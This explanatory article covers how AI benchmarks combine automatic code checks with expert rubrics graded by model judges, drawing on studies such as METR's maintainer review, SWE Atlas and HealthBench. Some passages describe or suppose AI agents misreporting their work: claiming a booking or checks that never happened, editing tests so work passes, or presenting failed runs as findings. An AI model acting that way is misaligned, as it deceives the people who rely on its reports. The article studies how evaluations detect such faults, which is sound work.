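# Combining automatic tests with expert-written rubrics in AI evaluation

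## Two ways of grading an AI system's work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method for grading them, which researchers use to measure what an AI system can do and to compare systems. Some tasks have a single right answer, so researchers can grade them against an answer key. But much of the work people now give AI systems has no answer key. Two programmers can fix the same bug in different ways, and two good letters to the same patient may have almost no sentences in common.

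Benchmark designers can grade an AI system's work automatically in two ways. They can write code that inspects what the system produced, or they can have experts in the field write yes/no questions about the work, which a judge, usually another AI model, answers. Many benchmarks use both methods on the same task. This is common for AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser and work through a job in many steps. Evaluations of coding agents typically use unit tests (short programs that run a piece of code and check the result) to establish correctness and a list of written criteria to assess the quality of the code, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

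### From attempt to grade

A task is one piece of work with defined inputs and success criteria. An AI system's results vary from run to run, so evaluators often have it attempt the same task several times. In Anthropic's terminology, each attempt is a trial, the transcript is the full record of what the system wrote and did, and the outcome is the state of things at the end. The transcript can differ from the outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

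These terms vary across the field. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls a task a "test item" and a set of tasks an "evaluation". It notes that others often call the set a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole.

A programmatic verifier is a program that inspects an AI system's output, or the effects of that output, and returns pass or fail without anyone's judgment. Each test inside it is called a code check. HumanEval, a coding benchmark that Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is a simple example. The model receives the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do, such as return a list with every number raised by one, and writes the rest. The verifier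 runs the finished function inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that keeps faulty or malicious code away from the rest of the machine. It calls the function on a list such as 1, 2, 3 and compares the result with the expected 2, 3, 4. The attempt passes only if every check passes, and the code's style doesn't affect the grade. When an agent's job is to change files or a database, the verifier inspects those instead.

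A rubric is a list of criteria, written for one task, that a grader uses to mark the response. An atomic criterion is a rubric item that covers only one thing, so a grader can answer it yes or no on its own. "The letter is accurate and polite" is not atomic, because neither answer is correct for a letter that is accurate but rude. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines a rubric more broadly, as a framework with discrete scoring levels, each with explicit criteria. Under that definition, a yes/no item is one with two levels. The judge is whoever applies the rubric, usually a language model, which evaluators also call an "LLM-as-a-judge" or an "autograder".

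HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, works this way. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version that runs in the testing framework Inspect, gives an example. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin and that she fears needles and low blood sugar. Six criteria apply to the tested model's reply. Four add points, including 7 for instructions on safety monitoring and 6 for addressing the fear of needles. The other two deduct points, and the larger deduction is 8 for fabricated clinical information. The judge model receives each criterion in a separate call, along with the conversation and an instruction to return its verdict in a fixed format, so one conversation may need 10 to 20 calls. Ordinary code then adds up the points and divides by the 22 positive points available. The example reply earns all 22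 and scores 1.0. If the judge had also found a fabrication, the score would have been 14 out of 22, or 0.64.

A single grade can also depend on running code first and judging afterwards. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate published machine-learning research from scratch. The agent sees the research paper but not the rubric, and submits a folder of code with one script that should regenerate the results. The benchmark's software copies the folder to a fresh machine and runs the script there, which separates results that the code produces from results that the agent typed into a file. Starace and colleagues included this rerun because they considered it infeasible in practice to establish that code is fully correct without running it. A judge model then grades each criterion separately as 1 or 0, with the paper and the relevant files in view,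 and the score is a weighted average of these verdicts. Even after the code has run, the judge must decide whether its output amounts to a replication.

### Origins

Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded machine-written code by how closely its text resembled a known correct program. Chen and colleagues, who introduced HumanEval in 2021, objected that many different programs can do the same job, and they found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on a standard resemblance measure. Their benchmark has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Researchers who worked on translating code between programming languages had already adopted testing. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) extended automatic checking to prose. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts built from 25 kinds of instruction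 that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas.

Starace and colleagues cite earlier uses of rubrics from 2023 and 2024, including a benchmark of legal work. In 2025, two OpenAI benchmarks applied expert rubrics on a large scale. PaperBench covers 20 research papers with 8,316 pass/fail criteria, developed with one of each paper's authors. HealthBench pairs 5,000 conversations with 48,562 criteria written by physicians, as Mehta, Panavas and colleagues note in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026). PaperBench had no good alternative, because no program could grade a whole replication attempt and a human expert could need tens of hours to grade one.

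### False passes and false fails

Both methods can produce false passes, which accept work that does not meet the requirement, and false fails, which reject work that does.

| | The work meets the requirement | The work does not meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **The grader passes it** | Correct pass | False pass |
| **The grader fails it** | False fail | Correct fail |

IFEval shows how a fix for false fails can produce false passes. One of its instructions tells the model to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model may put the sentence in bold, which in raw text means asterisks around the words. A program that searches for the exact string then doesn't find it and wrongly fails the response. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser check. It tests the original response and seven variants, made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination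 of these, and passes the response if any version passes. This check accepts the email, but it also accepts a response that exceeds a word limit if removing the first line brings it within the limit.

Under the looser check, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 followed every instruction rose from 76.9% to 79.3%. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, it rose from 43.1% to about 47%. Some of the increase comes from correcting false fails, but some may come from new false passes. Because the totals don't separate the two, Zhou and colleagues present the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

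Other false fails are caused by the task description. In an example Anthropic gives from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look in one particular place, so an agent can do the job properly and still fail. Judges also err in both directions. A judge can credit a reply with a warning it never gave, or miss a warning because the wording was unfamiliar.

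Sorting a grader's verdicts into the four cells requires some knowledge of the correct verdict from a source other than the grader. That source can be an expert's own verdict or a reference solution, which is work known to be correct. If the grader rejects a reference solution, either the grader or the task has a fault. Neither source helps much where competent people can reasonably differ, for example on whether a letter strikes the right tone. In such cases, calling a verdict "false" can mean little more than that most experts would have decided otherwise.

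### Reliability and validity

A grade is reliable if the same work would get it again, and valid if it means what people say it means. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford textbook, explains the difference with household instruments. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but inaccurate. One that fluctuates at random is unreliable and useless for measurement. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg whoever steps on it is perfectly reliable but completely invalid.

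Reliability has a standard definition in the theory of testing. Each observed score is a true score plus an error, and reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from the true scores:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Here σ_T² is the variance of the true scores across the systems under test, and σ_E² is the variance of the errors. Truong and Koyejo give an example in which benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the reliability is 0.90. The typical error in one system's score is then 5 × √(1 − 0.90), or about 1.6 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.2 points on either side. Two systems whose scores differ by less than that could easily switch places in a repeat evaluation.

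Grading is only one of several sources of the error. A system may produce better work on one run than on the next, and a different selection of tasks might have favoured a different system. A well-built programmatic verifier adds almost no error, since it gives the same result each time it checks the same file. A judge model may add some. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not deterministic, so it can give the same submission slightly different scores.

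Repeating an evaluation does not reveal a flaw in its validity. Truong and Koyejo imagine a highly reliable coding benchmark whose problems came from a popular tutorial site. The highest-scoring systems had that site in their training data, so the benchmark measures memory of particular solutions. Similarly, a judge that always favors longer answers will give the same verdicts each time, and a second judge with the same bias will agree with it.

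Truong and Koyejo follow recent work in treating a benchmark as valid for some conclusions and not for others. For example, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions can support the claim that one model scored higher than another on those questions without supporting the claim that it reasons better.

That distinction helps with a dispute about IFEval. Mehta and colleagues object that a model can pass by writing incoherent nonsense, provided it avoids, say, commas and the letter "c". They work at Surge AI, which makes expert-written rubrics, so they have an interest in the alternative, but their point is right. Nonsense without commas does meet the requirement "use no commas", so it should pass that test. The total score becomes misleading when someone treats it as a measure of how well a model follows instructions in general. Zhou and colleagues deliberately limited the benchmark to instructions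 that a program can verify, and it is a good measure of how well models follow those.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that deciding to automate grading creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score instead of what evaluators want to measure. A strict verifier can also undervalue good work. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking task and failed the task as written, although its solution served the customer better. Whether it deserved to fail depends on whether the task was meant to measure following the expected procedure or serving the customer.

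### Cohen's kappa

The usual way to examine the reliability of a judge is to give the same work to two graders and compare their verdicts. The simplest figure is the percentage of verdicts on which they agree. It can flatter them, because two graders who both say yes most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the formula, p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected by chance if each grader gave yes verdicts at random at its own overall rate. If grader A gives yes verdicts at rate a and grader B at rate b, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the graders agree less often than expected by chance.

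Take two pairs of graders who each give 100 verdicts.

| | Both yes | Both no | Only A yes | Only B yes | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 68% | 0.375 |
| Second pair | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 50% | 0.6 |

In the first pair, each grader gives a yes verdict 80 times. By chance alone, they would agree on yes in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and on no in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total of 0.68. Their actual agreement is 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. In the second pair, each grader gives a yes verdict 50 times. Chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

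The correction matters most when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Suppose grader A says yes to 80 responses out of 100 and grader B says yes to all 100 without reading them. They agree on 80% of the responses, the same as both pairs above. Chance agreement is also 80%, so kappa is 0.

One weakness of kappa is that it depends on the mix of verdicts. The first pair disagreed exactly as often as the second, so its lower kappa does not prove that they were more careless. With so few no verdicts, there was less opportunity to show agreement beyond chance. Kappas from benchmarks with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare, and it helps to know the raw agreement and the share of yes verdicts. For more than two graders, Truong and Koyejo point to two extensions of kappa, Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. All of these statistics measure only agreement, so two judges with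 the same bias can reach a kappa of 1.

### An invented example: 120 invoices

In an invented example, a company gives an AI agent 120 supplier invoices and a bank ledger and tells it to reconcile them by matching each invoice with a payment and identifying anything that doesn't fit. The agent must produce a reconciliation spreadsheet and a one-page memo to the finance director. After an attempt, a grader can examine the spreadsheet, the memo, the source files as the agent left them, and a transcript of the agent's actions.

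The task has twelve requirements. Five concern the files:

1. The workbook opens.
2. Its totals match the source records.
3. It contains no duplicate entries.
4. Its formulas are live, so that the totals change when the entries change.
5. The source files are unchanged.

Seven concern the memo:

6. It names the three invoices that have no matching payment.
7. It gives the correct unpaid total.
8. It explains the largest mismatch.
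9. It recommends a next step.
10. It claims no check that the agent did not make.
11. It suits its reader, the finance director.
12. It puts the main point first.

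## When it pays to use both methods

In the invoice task, a code-only grader could pass an attempt with a perfect workbook and a memo that describes checks the agent never made. A judge that reads the memo and a printout of the spreadsheet could pass a workbook whose totals are typed in instead of calculated by formulas. A second method costs time and money, so it is worth adding only if grading errors like these are common. Researchers have measured this mainly in software, because projects there already have tests and people who decide whether to accept new code.

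### What each method can detect

*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists the strengths and weaknesses of programmatic verifiers. They are repeatable, cost little to run, and can't be influenced by anything the agent writes. But they detect only the faults their authors wrote checks for, and they fail an agent that reaches a valid result in a way the author didn't expect. Shi and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells training data and builds benchmarks.

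Rubrics can cover reasoning, completeness and quality. In one task from FrontierCode, a coding benchmark described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the agent must write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the new function for the first line and sent the other lines straight to the error stream. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its output can't distinguish this from the better solution, which passes the whole message through the function. But someone reading the code can see that the agent's version will split the message in two if a developer later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else.

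A judge's main weakness is inconsistency. Shi and colleagues gave their judge three identical copies of one output, and it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the single model judge that the MCP-Atlas benchmark uses for all its tasks. They submitted the same input twice for each of 500 tasks, with the judge's randomness setting at zero, and the verdict changed on 72 of them. On 47 tasks, the judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer.

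A judge also can't assess what it doesn't receive. In one of Scale AI's financial tasks, the software that prepared documents for the judge dropped the charts. The judge gave a memo known to be perfect a score of only 0.5, yet it marked the items about the missing charts as correct while noting that it couldn't verify them.

### How often maintainers reject code that passes the tests

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two kinds of grading in a study published in March 2026. The study used SWE-bench Verified, which runs unit tests to grade an agent's code changes for 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from open-source projects. METR hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest.

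The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the issues. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to look for false fails. For each change, the maintainers decided whether to accept it or request more work, and gave their main reason. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written it.

Maintainers can be inconsistent too, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged into their main code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly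 half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for their inconsistency.

The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% baseline comes from only 47 changes. Its standard error is about 7 points, which METR's confidence intervals don't account for. This probably doesn't change the main result, because the unadjusted acceptance rates were between a third and a half of the test pass rates. The true baseline would have to be 50% or lower for the adjustment to close that gap.

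The right remedy depends on why the maintainers rejected a change. They rejected some because the code didn't resolve the issue or broke something else. These are false passes in the strict sense, and better tests might have caught them. They rejected others for code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. These rejections don't reveal errors in the tests, which were never meant to measure style, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. The mix of reasons also varied by model. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, so a ranking based on tests alone would overrate it.

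The tests made few errors in the other direction. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and METR found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change.

METR acknowledges several limits to its study. The results don't show that the models are incapable of acceptable work, because the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after feedback. Better prompting might fix many of the problems. The study covers 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects and one agent setup. The maintainers worked without the automated checks that normally accompany a change, and they may have recognised some of the human-written changes. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

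METR also found signs that the gap is widening, with acceptance rates rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test pass rates. This evidence is weak. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1.

An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and judged none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them also had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't work properly. The reviewers estimated that fixing a change that had passed would take a person 26 minutes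 on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers spent on a whole task.

Four changes are too few to give a reliable rate, and METR calls the time estimates very rough. Both projects also have unusually high standards. But the August 2025 study suggests that the March 2026 study may understate the problem. Missing tests were the most common fault in the code that passed in the earlier study, but METR told the maintainers in the later one to ignore them because nobody had asked the agents to write tests.

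### Tests and rubrics on the same tasks

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) compared tests with a rubric that a model judge applies, rather than with people as METR did. Scale AI released the benchmark in May 2026, with 284 tasks of three kinds from 18 open-source projects. The agent either answers a question about how a codebase works, writes tests, or refactors, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

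| Kind of task | Number | What code checks | What the judge checks | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a codebase | 124 | Nothing | A rubric with 10.5 items on average | Every rubric item |
| Writing tests | 90 | The agent's tests pass on the working code and fail on a deliberately broken copy | The agent's list of its new tests is accurate; a rubric with 17.1 items on average | The code check, the list and every required rubric item |
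| Refactoring | 70 | Existing tests still pass, hidden new tests pass, and the agent has not edited any test files | A rubric with 17.4 items on average | The code checks and every required rubric item |

Some rubric items are informative only and don't affect the result. For test writing, the required items cover whether the new tests are comprehensive, while items about their placement and style are informative. For refactoring, the required items cover maintainability, the removal of old code, and harmful changes, while items about documentation are informative.

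Raghavendra and colleagues ran eight models with the same simple agent software and compared how often each passed the code checks and the required rubric items. On refactoring, every model passed the code checks 60–80% of the time, but pass rates for the required rubric items were roughly 15 to 40 percentage points lower. On test writing, the gap was about 10 to 15 points.

The gap is narrower on test writing because the code check there is stricter, requiring the agent's tests to detect broken code. A refactoring can pass its tests with old functions and duplicate code still in place, since leftover code rarely changes what a program does.

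In one refactoring attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was supposed to replace a two-step procedure in k6, a load-testing tool, with one function that runs a piece of code and returns the stored result if the same request comes again. It added the function but left the old procedure in place, against an explicit instruction. A judge can find this fault by reading the change. The new function also ran the code again on every request, which a hidden test found by making the same request twice.

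Running code can also expose a weakness that is easy to miss when reading it. In a task on the document manager paperless-ngx, GPT-5.4 had to write tests for a function that processes email. It chose a case in which every message had already been read, and checked that the function returned 0 and left the mailbox unchanged. The test looks reasonable, but it also passed on the benchmark's broken copy of the function, because that copy does nothing except return 0.

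The size of the refactoring gap is less certain than its direction. Some of the gap comes from the judge's errors, which the pass rule magnifies because failing one item fails the whole rubric. If a rubric has 12 required items and the judge wrongly fails a met item 2% of the time, the judge will reject more than a fifth of perfect attempts, assuming the errors are independent. Raghavendra and colleagues checked their judge's reliability, but they did not correct the published gap for its errors. METR's result is stronger evidence because people made the decisions and METR used a human baseline to account for their noise. In both studies, tests alone passed a good deal of code that a careful reviewer would send back.

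### The 81% claim for FrontierCode

If both methods together catch more, a benchmark that uses both should make fewer grading errors. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, says its benchmark FrontierCode does. FrontierCode has 150 tasks and combines unit tests, limits on which files an agent may change, and code-quality criteria that a model judges. In its June 2026 announcement, Cognition advertises an "81% lower false positive rate compared to SWE-Bench Pro", a widely used coding benchmark that grades with tests. Further down, Lu and colleagues write that FrontierCode produces 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks".

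The two claims differ because false positives are only false passes, while misclassifications also include false fails. For a single comparison, both figures can be exactly right only if false fails also fell by 81% or if there were hardly any to begin with. The second claim also compares FrontierCode with several benchmarks instead of one. The announcement doesn't explain the difference, and the most likely reason is loose wording.

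Cognition made the measurement itself, by analysing records of agents' attempts. The text doesn't include the number of attempts, who decided which verdicts were wrong, or the standard they used. That standard could change the result a great deal. For example, passing a change that works but that no maintainer would merge is an error only if the standard is whether a maintainer would merge it. Cognition has no plans to publish the tasks, which protects them from leaking into training data but prevents outsiders from repeating the analysis.

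A large improvement is still plausible because SWE-Bench Pro has needed outside audits and repairs, as Zhang and colleagues note. But even if the 81% figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the rubric caused the improvement, because FrontierCode also differs in how its builders chose, wrote and reviewed the tasks. Until Cognition publishes its method, its claim about its own product is a weak reason to choose one design over another.

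### The case for keeping verdicts in code

Some benchmark designers leave the judge out so that its errors can't affect the score. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can add missing features to games built with Unreal Engine 5. Each of the 110 tasks has hidden tests that run the game, often with several connected players, and inspect what happens inside it. An attempt passes only if the project builds and every test passes.

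La and colleagues graded all 1,210 attempts a second time and got the same verdict on each one. Two experts reviewed 195 of the verdicts and upheld them all. The tests also rejected 550 (97%) of 567 reference solutions in which the researchers had inserted a fault. The tests would probably catch a smaller share of new faults, because the researchers had used these same faults to find and repair weak tests.

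Their work also shows that better automatic tests can sometimes catch failures that a builder might otherwise need a judge to find. Of 493 attempts that passed all the simpler tests, 209 failed at least one test that ran a full game session. A benchmark with only the simpler tests would have wrongly passed those 209 attempts.

But the experts compared the attempts with a specification of behaviour, which is also what the tests measure. GameEngineBench does not measure whether a studio would want to maintain the code, the kind of objection METR's maintainers often raised. Claude Opus 4.8 also helped write the benchmark's hidden tests, and GPT-5.5 looked for unfair or unclear tests. An error at that stage can still affect the score, though people can find it and need to correct it only once.

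Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional work in 55 fields from manufacturing to law, combines code with a model judge but uses code wherever code can check the result. Although the benchmark describes its verification as deterministic scripts, a minority of tasks need the judge, for example to assess a video clip or a rendered scene. In those tasks, the judge answers narrow yes/no questions about specific evidence, and code turns the answers into a score.

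Because of that preference, Sun and colleagues reject a task if the only way to grade it is to ask a model whether the result looks right. They would turn down "Design an RPG game with monsters", for instance, but accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. The second task is much easier to grade, but the agent no longer has to design anything.

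Code can also give wrong verdicts. Zhang and colleagues audited 82 of the benchmark's public tasks and confirmed that the graders for 27 of them accepted wrong work or rejected correct work. In one task, the agent has to assign transactions to customers. The grader compared five totals but didn't check the assignments, so it gave full marks to an attempt that put every transaction under "unknown customer". Such errors are repeatable, so adding the missing check fixes the fault in every later run, whereas a judge that gives different verdicts on identical inputs may keep doing so.

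### The case for human graders

Other evaluators rely on people instead. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Its earlier article *How close is AI to taking my job* argued that subjective evaluation of real tasks was underrated, since so many benchmarks were running into the same bottlenecks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models met 65% of the rubric items that the group would apply to an employee. They count this as failure because every piece of work would have gone back for revision. Hong (2026) tested six models in a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees.

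Experts can notice faults that nobody thought to test for. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on the tested models' answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic test that checked for a finished report with valid figures would have passed this work, and a judge without experience of such experiments might have passed it too.

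Human grading is slow, though. Hong and colleagues say their method takes more work than most standard benchmarks. Human grading is also noisier than people tend to assume. The maintainers who graded for METR rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had merged. Even with a written specification to follow, the two GameEngineBench experts at first disagreed on 3 of the 30 attempts they both reviewed.

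### Costs and the choice of method

Most of the work on a combined benchmark comes before the first run. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. For 150 tasks, that is more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person, not counting the time of Cognition's own reviewers.

Builders can save work by having a model write the verifiers, but these verifiers can miss serious errors. Shi and colleagues used coding models to generate 603 verifiers, all of which gave the reference answers full marks. The researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks. None of the 38 verifiers failed the altered document, and 25 still gave it a perfect score.

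A judge also adds to the cost of each run. SWE Atlas has about 4,060 rubric items, so testing one system three times, as its builders do, takes more than 12,000 verdicts. For a benchmark that people run only occasionally, this may add modestly to the cost of the attempts themselves. Sun and colleagues put the average cost of one attempt by a leading agent on Agents' Last Exam at $3 to $10. On GameEngineBench, which uses no judge, the highest-scoring model cost $42.20 per solved task, while a statistically tied model cost $7.01. A slow judge is a much bigger burden in training, where a grader may have to score a very large number of attempts.

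Code alone is enough when the requirements cover only behaviour or data that a program can inspect, and nobody will use the score to judge anything else. This is true of GameEngineBench, and of IFEval when people use it only to measure how well a model follows checkable instructions. A rubric alone suits work with nothing to run or compare, such as HealthBench's medical conversations or SWE Atlas's questions about codebases. Human graders make sense when there are few tasks and the results matter a lot, or when the experts have not yet managed to write down their standard.

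Both methods are worth using when the work must function and a person must also accept it. This includes most professional coding, and deliverables like the workbook and memo in the invoice task. A builder who is unsure can run a small version of METR's study before writing a rubric. Experts review a few dozen AI attempts that passed the code checks, mixed with human work, without knowing which is which. If they reject the AI's work much more often than the human work, their reasons can serve as a first draft of the rubric. If they don't, a judge would add cost and errors for little gain.

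## Sorting requirements into objective and subjective, and checking the sort

A builder who uses both methods must choose a grader for every requirement. Whether a requirement is objective and whether a program can grade it are separate questions, so the builder cannot simply assign objective requirements to code and subjective ones to a judge.

### Two questions and four classes

An item is objective if competent graders who see the same evidence should reach the same answer, and subjective if they can reasonably differ. An objective item can still be hard for a program to grade. For example, whether the invoice memo gives the correct unpaid total is objective, since anyone who knows the figure and reads the memo should give the same answer. But a program may get it wrong because the memo might give the amount as "£41,300" or "41.3k", and it probably contains several other totals.

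A program can also grade a subjective requirement. If the memo should be concise, a program can fail anything over 400 words and give the same result every time. The requirement is still subjective, because two finance directors can disagree about whether 380 words is too long.

Treating the two questions separately gives four useful classes of requirements. In the table below, an anchor is a written description or example of work that passes or fails.

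| Class | Description | Example | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code item | Objective, and a program can decide it | The workbook opens | A code check |
| Reader item | Objective, but someone has to read the work | The memo gives the correct unpaid total | A judge who has the correct figure |
| Anchored item | A matter of judgment, with written anchors | The memo puts the main point first | A judge who has the anchors |
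| Taste item | A matter of preference that experts can't pin down in writing | The memo is a pleasure to read | People, if anyone |

Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, makes some of the same distinctions for auditing AI tools used in human resources. Objective instructions are either syntactic, such as a word limit, or semantic, which take reading comprehension to check. Subjective instructions depend on how someone interprets tone or style. Shergadwala would use code to check everything a program can verify and keep model judges for meaning and style. This rule doesn't separate judgments that experts can anchor from preferences that they can't, which matters for the score because a verdict on a matter of taste mostly reflects who gave it.

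### The sorting questions

Before sorting, the builder splits any item that covers more than one thing, since its parts may belong in different classes. Four questions, asked in this order, then sort each item:

1. **Does the grader have the evidence?** Shergadwala leaves out conditional instructions of the form "if the person is eligible, do X". When X is missing from the text, a judge who doesn't know whether the person was eligible can't tell a correct omission from a failure. The builder has to supply the missing evidence or drop the item.
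2. **If two competent graders disagreed, would one of them have made a mistake?** If so, the item is objective, and question 3 comes next. If both could be right, it is subjective, and the builder goes to question 4.
3. **Could a program decide the item without rejecting a valid answer?** The builder lists several ways to meet the requirement, including odd ones, and several ways to appear to meet it. If a program would get all of them right, this is a code item. Otherwise it is a reader item.
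4. **Can experts describe a pass and a fail well enough for colleagues to reach the same verdicts on new work?** If they can, it is an anchored item. If they can't, it is a taste item.

The IFEval check that missed a postscript because it was in bold would have failed question 3, although the requirement itself was objective.

Builders can sometimes turn a reader item into a code item by changing the task, for example by telling the agent to put the unpaid total in a particular cell of the workbook. Shergadwala recommends designing products this way, with structured formats that code can check. This makes grading cheaper and more repeatable, but the item now tests whether the agent filled in a cell instead of whether the finance director will find the right figure in the memo.

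### Sorting the invoice task

Applied to the twelve requirements of the invoice task, the questions give this result:

| | Requirement | Class | How the grader decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The workbook opens | Code | Open it in a spreadsheet program |
| 2 | Its totals match the source records | Code | Recalculate the totals from the source files |
| 3 | It contains no duplicate entries | Code | Compare suppliers and invoice numbers, not just amounts |
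| 4 | Its formulas are live | Code | Change an entry and see whether the total changes |
| 5 | The source files are unchanged | Code | Compare them with copies made before the attempt |
| 6 | The memo names the three invoices with no payment | Reader | Compare the memo with the correct list |
| 7 | It gives the correct unpaid total | Reader | Compare the memo with the correct figure |
| 8 | It explains the largest mismatch | Reader, after rewriting | Compare the explanation with the cause in the records |
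| 9 | It recommends a next step | Reader | Look for an action that someone could take |
| 10 | It claims no check that the agent did not make | Reader | Compare each claim with the transcript |
| 11 | It suits the finance director | Anchored | Apply the company's description of a suitable memo |
| 12 | It puts the main point first | Anchored | Look for the overall result in the first two sentences |

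Code grades five of the twelve items and a judge grades the other seven, but only two of the twelve are subjective. A builder who treated everything the judge grades as subjective would put a false claim about a check (item 10) in the same category as an awkward tone.

Code could misgrade item 6, even though a program can search the memo for three invoice numbers. The program would wrongly fail a memo that identified an invoice by supplier and date instead, and it would wrongly pass one that listed the three invoices as paid.

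Item 8 isn't ready to sort. As written, it is subjective, because graders can reasonably differ over how much detail counts as an explanation. If the records show that the bank deducted a fee from one payment, the builder can rewrite the item to require that the memo identify the payment, give the size of the difference and attribute the difference to the fee. Each of those three parts is a reader item.

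Item 11 will probably never be fully objective. The company can write anchors for it, such as "explains any ledger code it uses" and "doesn't explain what an invoice is". The anchors should leave out whether this particular director would like the tone, which remains a matter of taste.

### How three benchmarks divide the work

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong et al., 2026) tests whether agents can cope when other agents give them outdated or contradictory information. The benchmark has 600 tasks with 3,284 checks. Code scores 1,147 of these (34.9%), and a model judge scores the other 2,137 (65.1%). Software wrote the tasks, ran a reference solution for each and derived the checks from what that solution did, so every task has at least one way to pass.

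In one task, a manager urges the agent to grant access to billing data immediately. A screenshot shows that two of the three approvals don't match the request. Code checks whether the agent opened the screenshot and whether the log contains the right approval entries. The judge decides five other items, including whether the agent told the manager about the mismatch and whether its report recommends resolving it before granting access.

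All five have definite answers, so they are reader items. One may belong in code, because it only requires a message to cite a permit number, a file path and a passcode, which a program could search for. The software sets the decisive fact in each task before it writes the checks, which suggests that most of the other judged items in the benchmark are factual too. The 65.1% is therefore the share of checks that need a reader, and the subjective share is probably much smaller.

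In *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), scripts grade tasks with an objectively verifiable answer, such as a specific file or the result of a mathematical optimisation. Model judges grade tasks with "subjective qualities or complex visual outputs", such as the look of a game or the layout of a web page. One judge reads the code, another looks at screenshots and recordings, and the score for a visual task is the average of their ratings.

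This rule merges the two questions. Complex visual output makes an item hard for a program to check, but it doesn't make the item subjective. In one AgencyBench scenario, the agent builds the board game Gomoku. Whether the board looks attractive is subjective, but whether a click places a stone on it is objective, even if the grader has to watch a recording to find out. The judges agreed closely with human graders (a kappa of 0.93 on 50 tasks), but a single figure can't show whether they did equally well on both kinds of item.

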